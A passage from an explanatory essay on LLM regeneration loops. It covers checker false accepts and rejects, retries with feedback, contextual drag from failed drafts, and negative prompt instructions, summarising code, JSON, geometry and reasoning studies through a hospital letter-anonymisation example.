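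In their breakdown of the errors, all 23 false accepts happened because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking program, and the altered text satisfied the instruction. A developer can prevent this by having code pass the text to the program. Of the 18 false rejects, 12 were wrong judgements about semantic constraints.

NSVIF also depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o mini, its F1 was 37.3, compared with 66.6 for the plain judge. GPT-4o mini misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education", which is the same mistake as checking anonymity by searching for a name.

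Adding a second judge reduces false accepts, but by less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If two judges with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$ erred independently, requiring both to accept would raise the admissible share at $a = 0.05$ from 33% to 83%. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders*, a conceptual paper on verification, that a second language model is not an independent check, because its errors arise in the same way as those of the first. If the second judge passed half of the bad outputs that the first wrongly accepted, the share would reach only 49%. The hospital would probably gain more by pairing a judge with the staff database, since the two can fail for different reasons.

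### When wrong programs pass their tests

The most thorough study of false accepts in resampling comes from programming, where a large enough set of tests can serve as ground truth. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The few tests that come with each problem served as the checker. The study counted a program as correct if it also passed the many additional tests in extended versions of the collections, so a false accept was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

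In one problem, a model had to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Its function also converted every number to an integer. The program passed the original tests because they used only integers, but it failed when the extended tests included decimals.

The study sampled at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. All are now several generations old. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This sets a ceiling. With unlimited attempts, a weak model's accuracy approaches $P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes})$, the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over problems. If

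$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}),$$

then the weak model cannot match one attempt by the strong model, however many attempts it gets. Many of the weaker models fell below GPT-4o's line.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write fragile programs. The formula for the admissible share may explain part of the effect more simply. A weaker model has a lower $a$, so even with the same $t$ and $f$, a larger share of its accepted programs are wrong. Problems whose tests were poor caused most of the gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

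They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored zero. They ignored the cost of computing. When a false accept lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, which means not using the model at all.

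This happens because most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, as in the nine-to-one example. An appendix describes Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval with two groups of problems. The model's programs are correct 87% of the time on the easy group, which has 58% of the problems, and 13% of the time on the hard group, which has the other 42%. The tests pass every correct program ($t = 1$) and a quarter of incorrect ones ($f = 0.25$). A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third.

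If a false accept does $C$ times as much harm as a correct program does good, an accepted program is worth having only when its chance of being correct exceeds $C/(1+C)$. For $C = 1$ the threshold is 50%, so only the first two attempts are worthwhile. For $C = 4$ it is 80%, which allows one attempt. For $C = 10$ it is 91%, and even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. A hospital using a checker and a model of this quality would be in this last position if it considered exposing a complainant ten times as bad as leaving a letter unsummarised.

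The best limit on attempts is not always low. For the Code Llama and Command models, the rate of false accepts rose slowly with the number of attempts, and when false accepts did little harm, the best limit was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed, and they have no evidence about how much harm false accepts do in real use.

In a separate test, the prompts also asked for a naming style, short lines or a comment on every line. Wrongly accepted programs followed these instructions less often than correct programs did, for every model and every style rule. Harder problems might lead to both incorrect programs and missed style instructions, so one need not cause the other.

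The ceiling also applies to semantic constraints on prose, since it follows from the arithmetic for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs. The study's particular numbers don't carry over, because its tests were written by people and, in its set-up, never rejected a correct program. A model judge also rejects some good outputs, which causes a different problem in a regeneration loop.

### When a false reject spoils a good draft

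In plain resampling, a false reject usually only leads to another attempt. If there are no false accepts, the average number of attempts rises from $1/a$ to $1/(at)$, or by about 5% when $t = 0.95$. The exception is a checker that always rejects the same kind of good output, as the crude search for "Helen" does with summaries that mention St Helen's.

Tightening changes this, because the next prompt indicates that something was wrong. Suppose the crude search rejects a version of draft C that mentions St Helen's, and the program sends the draft back with the message "The summary must not identify the complainant". The draft has no real fault, but the model will probably change something. If it replaces the hospital's name with other details, such as "a pharmacist" and "14 March", the new version identifies Helen Marsh but passes the search, so a false reject has led to a false accept.

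Consider a loop that makes one revision after a rejection and returns the result. Let $d$ be the chance that revising an admissible draft spoils it, and $r$ the chance that revising an inadmissible one repairs it. The share of admissible outputs changes by

$$(1-a)(1-f)\,r \;-\; a(1-t)\,d.$$

With $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $d = 0.3$, revision must repair at least 7% of the bad drafts it receives to improve results overall when $a = 0.5$, and at least 60% when $a = 0.9$. False rejects therefore do the most damage when the model already does well, because there are more good drafts to spoil and fewer bad ones to repair.

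The measurements again come from programming. In many systems for revising code, a model writes both the program and its tests, and a correct program fails if the tests are wrong. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted these false alarms on 182 competition problems. With GPT-5.2, TextGrad, in which a model criticises the code, raised false alarms about correct programs on 113 problems on average. ConTested, which revises tests and programs together, did so on 105. For comparison, the model's first attempts solved about 114 problems.

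False alarms do not always ruin the program, and this count does not show how often they did. TextGrad raised the share of problems solved from 62.7% to 69.9%, so it fixed more programs than it broke. ConTested lowered the share to 55.6%, and with the three other models it also solved fewer problems than the unrevised programs did. The set-up may be partly responsible, since ConTested originally relied on a stronger model or a person to correct the tests, and here the same model did everything.

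ExeCRE tries to assess the checker's reliability before letting it trigger a revision. A model writes ten simple, slow reference programs for each problem. The system runs them on hundreds of random inputs and records which programs agree with the majority on each input. It then scores each program's reliability using a statistical method for estimating annotators' error rates without knowing the true answers. The highest-scoring program supplies extra tests if its score is at least 0.95; otherwise, the system uses only the tests published with the problem. With GPT-5.2, false alarms fell to 14 problems, and the share of problems solved rose to 72.8%.

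The statistical method assumes that the reference programs err independently, which is doubtful when one model wrote all ten. When Dong and colleagues looked for an effect of shared mistakes, the rate at which the system trusted a wrong reference program stayed between 3% and 14%, with no clear trend as the wrong programs agreed more with each other. This is somewhat reassuring, although a few of the groups they compared were small.

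The hospital could not copy this method directly, because summaries cannot be run on random inputs the way ten programs can, but it could copy the fallback. When the judge rejects a draft but a check against the staff database finds no errors, the program can resample from the original prompt instead of asking for a revision. A false rejection then wastes one attempt.

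## When feedback and stricter instructions raise the pass rate

The argument's third premise is that a model is more likely to produce an admissible output from a tightened prompt than from the original. The best reason to believe this is that a checker often has information that the prompt lacks. A model summarising Helen Marsh's letter has no access to the hospital's rota, so it cannot determine that only one person fits the words "night pharmacist". Sampling again from the same prompt doesn't supply that information, but an error message can.

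Suppose a summary is admissible only if it omits both the job title and the date. Under the original prompt, the model omits each of them 30% of the time, independently. One attempt then succeeds 9% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds about 25% of the time. Suppose also that the model omits a detail 90% of the time once a feedback message has named it. A retry succeeds 81% of the time if the message names both details. If the message names only the job title, the retry succeeds 27% of the time, and removing the date usually takes another retry.

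When a model fails despite having all the information it needed, sampling again from the same prompt might work as well as retrying with a stricter one.

### What a tightened retry has to beat

Most studies compare a loop of several attempts with a single attempt. That comparison cannot support the third premise, because resampling also improves on a single attempt. In the earlier example of the hospital's mixed letters, 64% of summaries pass on the first attempt, and 80.5% pass within three attempts from the unchanged prompt. The comparison would therefore make a useless error message appear to add 16 points.

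The opposite mistake is to compare the success rate of retries with that of first attempts. After one failure, most of the hospital's remaining letters are hard, and resampling succeeds on only 37% of them. If a retry with a stricter prompt succeeded on 45%, it would look worse than a first attempt but would still be better than resampling.

Cost matters too, because a retry prompt that includes the failed draft and a message is longer than the original. If a fresh sample costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a tightened retry costs $c'$ and succeeds with probability $q$, the retry gives more successes for the money when

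$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{c'}{c}.$$

If including the error message makes a retry cost 15% more, the message has to raise the pass rate from 37% to at least 43% to justify the extra cost. That extra cost grows with each round if the loop keeps all earlier drafts and messages in the prompt.

None of the studies described below that used an outside checker compared the loop with fresh samples using the same amount of compute, but their first-attempt results allow a rough test. If a share $\bar p$ of first attempts succeed, then $k$ fresh samples per request succeed on at most $1-(1-\bar p)^k$ of requests. This is an upper limit because applying the average success rate to every request overstates what resampling achieves. A loop that exceeds this limit must owe some of its success to the tightened prompts, but a result below it doesn't show whether tightening helped.

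### Stating the rule in the first prompt

The cleanest comparison of a strict prompt with a loose one, which involves no retries, comes from Singhvi and colleagues' evaluation of DSPy's assertions. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a short and a full version of the instructions for writing tweets and quizzes. For tweets, the short version asked only for a tweet that answers a question. The full version also asked that the tweet be engaging, faithful to the source, under 280 characters and free of hashtags. The model had one attempt at each question with each version, using 500 test questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

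The full instructions raised compliance with the rules about form. The share of tweets without hashtags rose from 3.0% to 19.8%, and the share of quizzes in valid JSON rose from 2.8% to 37.6%. The instructions did not improve the qualities that a model had to judge, including faithfulness, which they asked for. The share of engaging tweets went from 36.4% to 32.2%, and the share of faithful ones from 81.2% to 79.0%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. The tweets came from an old model, so this may not hold for newer ones.

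### Retries in DSPy

Singhvi and colleagues then added retries to the full instructions and compared the results with a single attempt. They used Suggest, which continues with the failed output when the retries run out. The last column below gives the smallest number of fresh samples per request that could have matched the result, even with a perfect checker to pick out the good ones.

| Task and requirement | Checked by | One attempt | With retries | Fresh samples needed |
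| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiz: valid JSON | code | 37.6% | 98.8% | at least 10 |
| Quiz: includes the right answer | code | 34.8% | 76.6% | at least 4 |
| Tweet: no hashtags | code | 19.8% | 67.6% | at least 6 |
| Search queries: short and not repeated | code | 66.2% | 88.0% | at least 2 |
| Tweet: engaging | model | 32.2% | 36.4% | at least 2 |
| Tweet: faithful to the source | model | 79.0% | 70.4% | 1 |

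Resampling can't explain the gain in valid JSON, which is too large given that DSPy's default allowed only two retries for a failed condition. It probably can't explain the gain in tweets without hashtags either. For the search queries and the engaging tweets, one extra sample from the original prompt might have worked as well as the feedback. A single attempt produced more faithful tweets than retrying with feedback did.

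In a fourth task, the model wrote paragraphs with citations, and a model judged whether each cited passage supported the text before it. Retries raised the average share of faithful citations from 78.8% to 90.8%. This is the study's best result for a semantic constraint, but drawing two or three fresh samples could plausibly have produced a similar gain.

Singhvi and colleagues also measured whether the final outputs improved. They gave each quiz a validity score, which was zero unless the quiz was in valid JSON and included the right answer. For quizzes that passed both checks, the score averaged those checks with a third, on whether the wrong answers were plausible. The validity score rose from 30.5 to 70.5 out of 100. For the question-answering task that used the search queries, the share of correct answers rose only from 41.6% to 43.0%. A similar composite score for tweets barely changed,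 from 30.5 to 30.6.

They attribute the result for tweets to conflicting suggestions. The program checks five requirements in order, and a rewrite that repairs one can undo another. A faithfulness check without access to the source material also handicapped the program. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, Park (2025) also finds that full regeneration from feedback often breaks constraints the earlier draft had met, and instead has the model edit only the faulty parts.

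In another arm of the experiment, DSPy's optimiser selected worked examples in advance and added them to the first prompt, and the program ran without retries. Every quiz was in valid JSON, and the validity score was 81.7, compared with 70.5 with retries. Using assertions both during example selection and at run time raised the score to 87.2. For a task that a program will repeat thousands of times, improving the first prompt may therefore be better than retrying, since each retry of a failed request adds another call.

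### When every first draft fails

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested the loop on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, the model identified the people, places or organisations involved in one question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. At each of these three steps, it had to return JSON that fitted a schema. For example, the schema fixed the form of identifiers and limited a note on the facts to 250 characters. Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, checked the output. If the output failed, the program added it and Pydantic's error message to the conversation and retried up to three times.

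The retry loop completed all three steps in 948 of 973 runs. The models failed 704 of 2,896 first attempts, and later attempts fixed 679 of those failures. Seven of the nine models completed every run.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it wrapped each one in a code fence (the markers that set off a block of code in a formatted document), even though the prompt had told it not to. After one error message, 240 of the 475 second attempts passed, and by the fourth attempt 451 had.

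Verma points out that no arm of the study retried without the error message, so the design cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again. But Haiku ran at temperature zero and had just failed all 475 times in the same way, so fresh samples from the same prompt would almost certainly have failed too. About half of the tightened retries passed, so there is little doubt that the third premise holds for this kind of fault.

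Removing the fences with code may have been a better remedy than the retry. Verma also stripped them from the stored outputs and validated the outputs again. Summed over the three steps, 261 of Haiku's 475 first drafts were valid without the fence. A line or two of code would have fixed more drafts than the first retry did, at no extra cost.

The other 214 drafts also had a second fault inside the fence, usually a text field that was too long. Pydantic could not parse a fenced output, so its message reported only invalid JSON. The model received the length error only after it had dropped the fence. In 24 cases it ran out of attempts with a field still too long, and that same field had been too long since the first draft. In 23 of these cases, the model received the length error only once, with one attempt left.

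This is like the letter example with a message that names only the job title. Across all models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported a parsing error when the output also broke the schema in another way. Verma proposes removing the fence first and building the message from the remaining errors. That seems sensible, but Verma did not test it, and it might not fix every case. In the one run that GPT-4o mini failed to complete, the last three drafts all broke the same identifier rule, although each error message had stated the required pattern.

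The other eight models failed 229 first attempts, and the loop repaired all but one. These repairs are weaker evidence for the third premise. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, passed 76% of its first attempts, and the loop repaired all 59 of its failures. Three fresh samples, each with the same 76% chance of passing, would leave less than one of the 59 unrepaired on average. They would leave more if some questions were harder than others, but we can't tell how many more from Verma's data.

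A smaller test with Haiku compared three versions of the first prompt. The normal version forbade code fences once. A stricter version opened with "CRITICAL", forbade them in capital letters and included a warning that any response beginning with one would be rejected. The third version showed a correct example beside a fenced one. Across first attempts and retries, 49% of outputs had a fence under the normal prompt, 34% under the stricter one and 25% with the examples. Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is better, because the groups differed in size and did not use matched questions. The order is consistent with DSPy's results, where examples also worked better than instructions.

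All of these checks concern form. Verma did not measure whether the answers were correct, so a run could complete with a false answer in valid JSON. If the hospital used such a schema with a field for the summary, draft B would pass on the first attempt.

### Detailed feedback against a bare rejection

A stricter prompt can include a description of what was wrong with the previous output or only the fact that it failed. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of feedback on layouts generated from descriptions of furnished rooms, such as a dormitory shared by a messy student and a tidy one. These requirements are closer to the hospital's rule than a JSON schema is, because a layout can be well formed and still not match the description.

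Their checker consisted of 50 small programs that GPT-5.4 wrote for each description to test distances, directions and overlaps between objects. The system combined the programs' votes, weighting each program by its reliability, which it estimated from about ten layouts labelled by a user and many more unlabelled ones. When the checker rejected a layout, the model that generated it received the layout back with either the verdict alone or the verdict and reasons, most reliable first. The model had up to ten attempts. For each of five descriptions, a person then judged 25 finished layouts from each version of the loop.

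| Checker and feedback | Layouts the person accepted | Average attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checker, one attempt | 23.4% | 1 |
| A vision model, with reasons | 40.8% | 2.9 |
| Combined programs, bare rejection | 65.6% | 6.4 |
| Combined programs, with reasons | 89.6% | 2.2 |

With the same checker, adding reasons to rejections raised the share of acceptable layouts by 24 points and cut the number of attempts by about two thirds. However, bare rejections from the good checker worked better than rejections with reasons from the poor one. On one description, the loop with the vision model did slightly worse than a single attempt with no checker, because the vision model accepted many bad layouts, which ended the loop before feedback could improve them.

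Both versions differ from resampling because they put the failed layout in the prompt. Single attempts succeeded between 14% and 34% of the time, depending on the description. At those rates, resampling with a perfect checker and up to ten fresh samples would succeed on about 90% of requests, after 4.2 attempts on average. The loop with reasons reached the same success rate in about half as many attempts, even with an imperfect checker, so its advantage over resampling is mainly that it needs fewer attempts. The loop with bare rejections had a lower success rate than this estimate and needed more attempts. Checker errors explain some of that, but a failed draft with no explanation may also be worse than no draft at all because of contextual drag, the tendency of a model to repeat similar errors when a failed draft is in its prompt.

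Giving reasons for rejections did not always help. On one of the five descriptions the two versions tied, and on another the person accepted every layout from the loop with bare rejections but only 84% from the loop with reasons. On that description, the loop with bare rejections used all ten attempts every time, so the checker probably rejected layouts that the person would have accepted.

### Feedback from a solver

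A solver can give more exact feedback than combined votes. In *Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification*, Sultan, Stern and Shahaf (2025) had models write formal proofs for 50 school-level geometry problems. A checker built on a logic solver tested each proof and reported the first error it found, which could be a badly formed step, a step that relied on something not yet established, or a proof that stopped short of its goal. If a premise was missing, the checker named it and listed everything established so far.

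Each run allowed up to five attempts, and the prompt kept all earlier proofs and messages. The baseline was again a single attempt. The fourth column below gives the ceiling for five fresh samples.

| Model | One attempt | Five attempts with feedback | Ceiling for five fresh samples | Three runs of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 10% | 38% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 58% | 71% | 72% |
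| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 58% | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 80% | 94% | 88% |

These are large gains over a single attempt, but all four results are below the ceiling, so they do not prove that the feedback helped. It probably did help o1, because fresh samples could come near 41% only if o1 had almost the same chance of success on every problem. That is unlikely, since Sultan and colleagues chose the problems evenly from five levels of difficulty. It is unclear whether feedback helped the other three models.

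Badly formed steps were the most common fault, and the models corrected them easily once the checker pointed them out. Steps with unmet premises were rarer but often remained after several rounds of feedback, even though the feedback identified the missing premise. Sultan and colleagues conclude that checking removes the superficial errors and leaves failures of reasoning as the main obstacle. DSPy's results fit this pattern, with large gains for JSON and hashtags but small or doubtful gains for constraints on meaning.

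Sultan and colleagues also found that models sometimes made no progress within a run, so they allowed up to two restarts from an empty conversation. The last column shows how much the restarts helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, solved 10 more of the 50 problems in its second and third runs. Part of that gain comes from having ten more attempts, but a restart also clears the failed proofs from the conversation.

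As with DSPy, improving the first prompt could work about as well as the feedback loop. When the prompt contained proofs of structurally similar problems and only the theorems those proofs used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 60% of the problems in one attempt. With randomly chosen examples and the full list of theorems, it solved 58% in up to five attempts with feedback. GPT-5 and Gemini still solved more problems with the loop than with the better prompt alone, and every model did best with both.

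### Revision without an outside checker

According to Verma, Huang and colleagues found that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they review and revise their own output without external feedback. Verma therefore distinguishes this kind of self-correction from a loop with a validator.

In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured one round of self-correction on arithmetic puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition mathematics. The table gives average accuracy before and after the round for three methods. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and revises it. In Self-Tick, it writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions and uses the ones its answer fails as feedback. In Self-Thought, the paper's own method, it writes a structured description of the problem, with its variables and constraints, then solves the problem again from that description.

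| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Tick | Self-Thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 27% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 32% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 49% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 45% | 72% |

The two methods that rely on criticism lowered average accuracy in seven of the eight cases. With Self-Tick, o3-mini's accuracy on one arithmetic puzzle fell from 87% to zero, a drop so extreme that it may reflect a formatting fault and overstate the harm. All four models are now several generations old, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

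Wan and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. On the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, DeepSeek-R1 got 84.7% of the puzzles right at first. With Self-Refine, it corrected wrong answers on 5.1% of the puzzles but spoiled right answers on 37.8%, so accuracy fell to 52.0%. If a perfect checker had sent back only the wrong answers and the model had revised them in the same way, accuracy would have risen to 89.8%.

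So an outside checker helps even when it returns only a verdict, because it protects good outputs from revision. One line of arithmetic can verify a Game of 24 answer, but the hospital has no equally simple test for anonymity. If it asks the model to reconsider every summary, the model will restore the date in some versions of draft C.

Self-Thought improved all four averages without an outside checker, which is evidence against a general claim that self-correction cannot work. Its gains were largest on tasks with a clear procedure, such as word sorting, where GPT-4o mini went from 55% to 100%. The average gains for the two stronger reasoners were only 5 and 3 points. The method may work more by giving the model a better prompt for a second attempt than by detecting errors, which would make it similar to using worked examples in DSPy and similar proofs in geometry.

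These figures compare a revised answer with a first answer, and generating a second fresh sample would take less computation than generating both Self-Thought's description and its new solution. Wan and colleagues cite a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which majority voting among several independent answers could outperform self-correction when the number of answers equalled the number of correction steps. Majority voting suits questions with one right answer. It would not help the hospital much, since two safe summaries rarely use the same words, and the most common kind of draft may well be like draft B.

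### Why later retries gain less

*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) followed a system for editing and analysing images through up to five attempts. One Gemini model planned the operations, such as blurring the smallest object, and software tools carried them out. A second Gemini model compared the result with the instruction and explained any failure. The planner then received the failed plan and the explanation. The study covered ten types of task, with 200 images each.

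About 62% of tasks passed on the first attempt. The total reached 70% after the second attempt, 75% after the third and 79% after the fifth. The second attempt solved 21% of the tasks still unsolved, the third 17%, and the fourth and fifth about 8% each. Dixit recommends limiting retries and reports that after a failure the planner often reworded its previous plan without changing what the plan did.

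Resampling produces a curve of the same shape whenever tasks vary in difficulty, as it did with the hospital's letters, so the curve alone does not show that the feedback stopped working. Only a comparison with fresh samples on the same unsolved tasks could distinguish the two explanations.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about the study. An output counts as a success if the second model accepts it, so the totals include that model's false accepts. Dixit also reports that later attempts corrected 25–33% of initial failures, but a rise from 62% to 79% implies about 45%. Dixit does not explain the difference.

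Later retries can succeed more often than earlier ones. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none of its first attempts and 51% of its second attempts. The third and fourth attempts repaired 211 of the remaining 235 cases, or about 68% per attempt. These retries did better because once the code fence was gone, Pydantic could parse the output and report the error the fence had hidden, which gave the model new information.

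This suggests stopping when the latest message contains nothing new, as Handschuh and colleagues do by ending a loop after the same error occurs twice in a row. But this rule can stop too early. In 165 cases, Haiku's second attempt still had a code fence and so caused the same kind of parsing error as the first. The rule would have abandoned all 165, yet 142 of them passed within the next two attempts. A developer with logs from past runs can set the limit for each type of error by counting how often another retry succeeded after the error had occurred once, twice and three times.

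## When failed drafts and prohibitions lower the pass rate

The text added to tighten a prompt can make the model less likely to produce an output that meets the constraints. A failed draft can make the next attempt more likely to repeat the same error, a ban can draw attention to the forbidden word, and a growing list of rules can make the model less likely to follow each one. None of the measurements below come from anonymised summaries, but several compare the longer prompt with a fresh start on the same requests. The studies of feedback with an outside checker did not include that comparison.

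### A wrong draft in the prompt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, reasoning about code and the Game of 24. They tested the three proprietary models only on the mathematics. Some prompts contained only the question, and others also included one or two wrong drafts of a solution. When a prompt included drafts, they told the model to check each one step by step, give a verdict on it and then write a correct solution.

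The three strongest open-weight models on each task supplied the drafts. The questions were deliberately hard, and each was included only if those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers to it. Such questions matter most in a regeneration loop because another attempt has a real chance of succeeding.

Ten of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, qualified. On those ten, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. Most open-weight models lost 10–20 points on the mathematics tasks, and a few gained slightly on one competition.

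A loss as large as GPT-OSS-20B's reverses the third premise. On a question with exactly those average rates, at least one of three fresh attempts would succeed 89% of the time, compared with 67% if the second and third prompts contained a wrong draft. Extra attempts did not close the gap in the experiment either. With five fresh attempts, GPT-OSS-20B solved an AIME question at least once 83% of the time, compared with 40% when all five prompts contained a wrong draft.

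Part of GPT-OSS-20B's loss came from the instruction to check the draft. On another competition, HMMT 2025, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 42.3% with a draft alone, and to 20.5% when the prompt also told it to check the draft. The other models showed no difference this large between the two prompts on that competition, so the headline figure for GPT-OSS-20B probably overstates the effect of a draft alone.

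Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly with no outside checker. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while majority voting among independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

Something similar happens to AI agents, which act by calling software tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed, and attributes this to the word-for-word record of the failed call. It also points out that attempts within one conversation are not independent draws. The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ therefore doesn't apply to a loop that keeps its failures in the prompt, and it will overestimate the chance of success if those failures encourage repetition.

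### How close the next answer stays to the draft

Any long, distracting text could lower accuracy, so a drop doesn't show that the model is following the draft. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it does with the Game of 24, where every answer is a formula that can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers as leaves and the operations as internal nodes. The tree edit distance between two formulas is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one node.

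For example, suppose the numbers are 1, 4, 7 and 8, and the wrong draft is $(8-4)\times(7+1)=32$. Changing only the plus sign to a minus gives a correct formula, $(8-4)\times(7-1)=24$. The formula $8\times(7-4)\times 1=24$ is also correct, but it takes several changes to reach.

Two attempts at the same puzzle will resemble each other somewhat anyway, so the study measured the draft's distance from answers written with and without it in the prompt. Across the models, answers written with the draft in the prompt were clearly closer to it. They were still closer when the prompt no longer said that the model could reuse sound ideas from the draft, so that permission was not the cause.

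Staying close to a failed draft can help when the fault is small, such as one wrong sign, because the best correction is nearby. But if the whole approach is wrong, a model that stays close will probably fail again. The hospital's draft B, which gives the writer's job title and the date, could need either a small correction or a new approach. A model given this draft might replace "night pharmacist" with "member of the night pharmacy team" and keep the rest, and the department heads would still know who wrote the letter.

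### Why a label does not remove the effect

A regeneration loop tells the model that the draft failed, but these models may not have noticed the errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt that called the draft "INCORRECT" several times and told the model not to copy the draft's final answer. The table gives accuracy on the ten AIME questions and on 653 Game of 24 puzzles.

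| Model | AIME: no draft | Wrong draft | Labelled as wrong | Game of 24: no draft | Wrong draft | Labelled as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5% | 53.1% | 60.6% | 75.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% |
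| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 30.6% | 41.9% | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% |

The label helped in most cases. On the Game of 24, it recovered some of the loss for every model and nearly all of it for GPT-OSS-20B, but every model in the table still did worse with a labelled draft than with no draft. Across all eight tasks, accuracy was lower with a labelled draft than with no draft in 42 of 48 comparisons. Five of the six exceptions came from a set of multiple-choice questions, where knowing that one option is wrong improves the odds of even a guess.

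The label did not remove the effect because a model can recognise an error and still be influenced by it. Even with the label, answers to the Game of 24 stayed closer to the draft than answers written without the draft. Cheng and colleagues also analysed only the runs in which the model had correctly judged an unlabelled draft to be wrong. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B still answered only 28.5% of the AIME questions correctly. Nemotron-32B reached 93.3%, above its 83.8% without a draft, so some models can apparently benefit from a wrong draft once they have rejected it. This selection inflates every model's score, because runs with a correct verdict are likely to be the better runs.

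The label also contains very little information, because it marks the final answer as wrong without identifying which step went wrong. The study did not test a draft accompanied by an exact error message.

### Telling a model what not to write

Prohibitions are a common way to tighten a prompt. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts found in software, reports that about 31% contain at least one negative instruction. Many developers suspect that naming a forbidden word makes a model more likely to use it.

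Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each of the 2,500 prompts asked for a one-word answer with an obvious best choice, such as the capital of France. Rana first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the obvious word without a ban. Rana then sampled 16 answers to a second version of each prompt, which told the model not to use that word.

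The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. A ban is therefore least reliable against the words the model is most likely to write without it. The ban still reduced the use of those words overall, because the model would otherwise have used them at least 80% of the time.

Rana looked for backfiring by comparing the forbidden word's probability with and without the ban. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of these failures, but also in 13% of the successes. So a ban can make the word more likely, but most failures have another cause. Even when the ban raised the probability, the most likely answer avoided the word more often than not.

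Rana's averages, weighted by the number of prompts, imply that the ban lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points when $P_0$ was 0.8 or higher. When $P_0$ was below 0.2, the average effect was close to zero, since small reductions on most prompts offset large increases on a few. A ban on something the model has just written is more likely to help than one added as a precaution, because the failed draft is evidence that $P_0$ was high. If draft A names Helen Marsh, for example, it is reasonable to forbid the name, but also forbidding twenty details that no draft has mentioned may achieve nothing.

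The model processes text in 28 successive layers, and Rana then looked for the layers where failures differ from successes. Rana copied the internal values at one layer from a run without the ban into a run with it. Copying at early layers changed nothing. At the last few layers, copying raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points where the ban had worked, and lowered it by up to 15 points where the ban had failed. Rana concludes that in most failures the final layers do not suppress the word.

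These results come from one small model giving one-word answers. When the best word is forbidden, the model has to give a worse answer. A model writing a summary can nearly always rephrase to avoid a word, so bans may work better there. The results provide little evidence about banning a meaning, which draft B can express without using any forbidden word.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar effect in nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. The title refers to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. Each prompt introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured the probability of the forbidden word as the next token.

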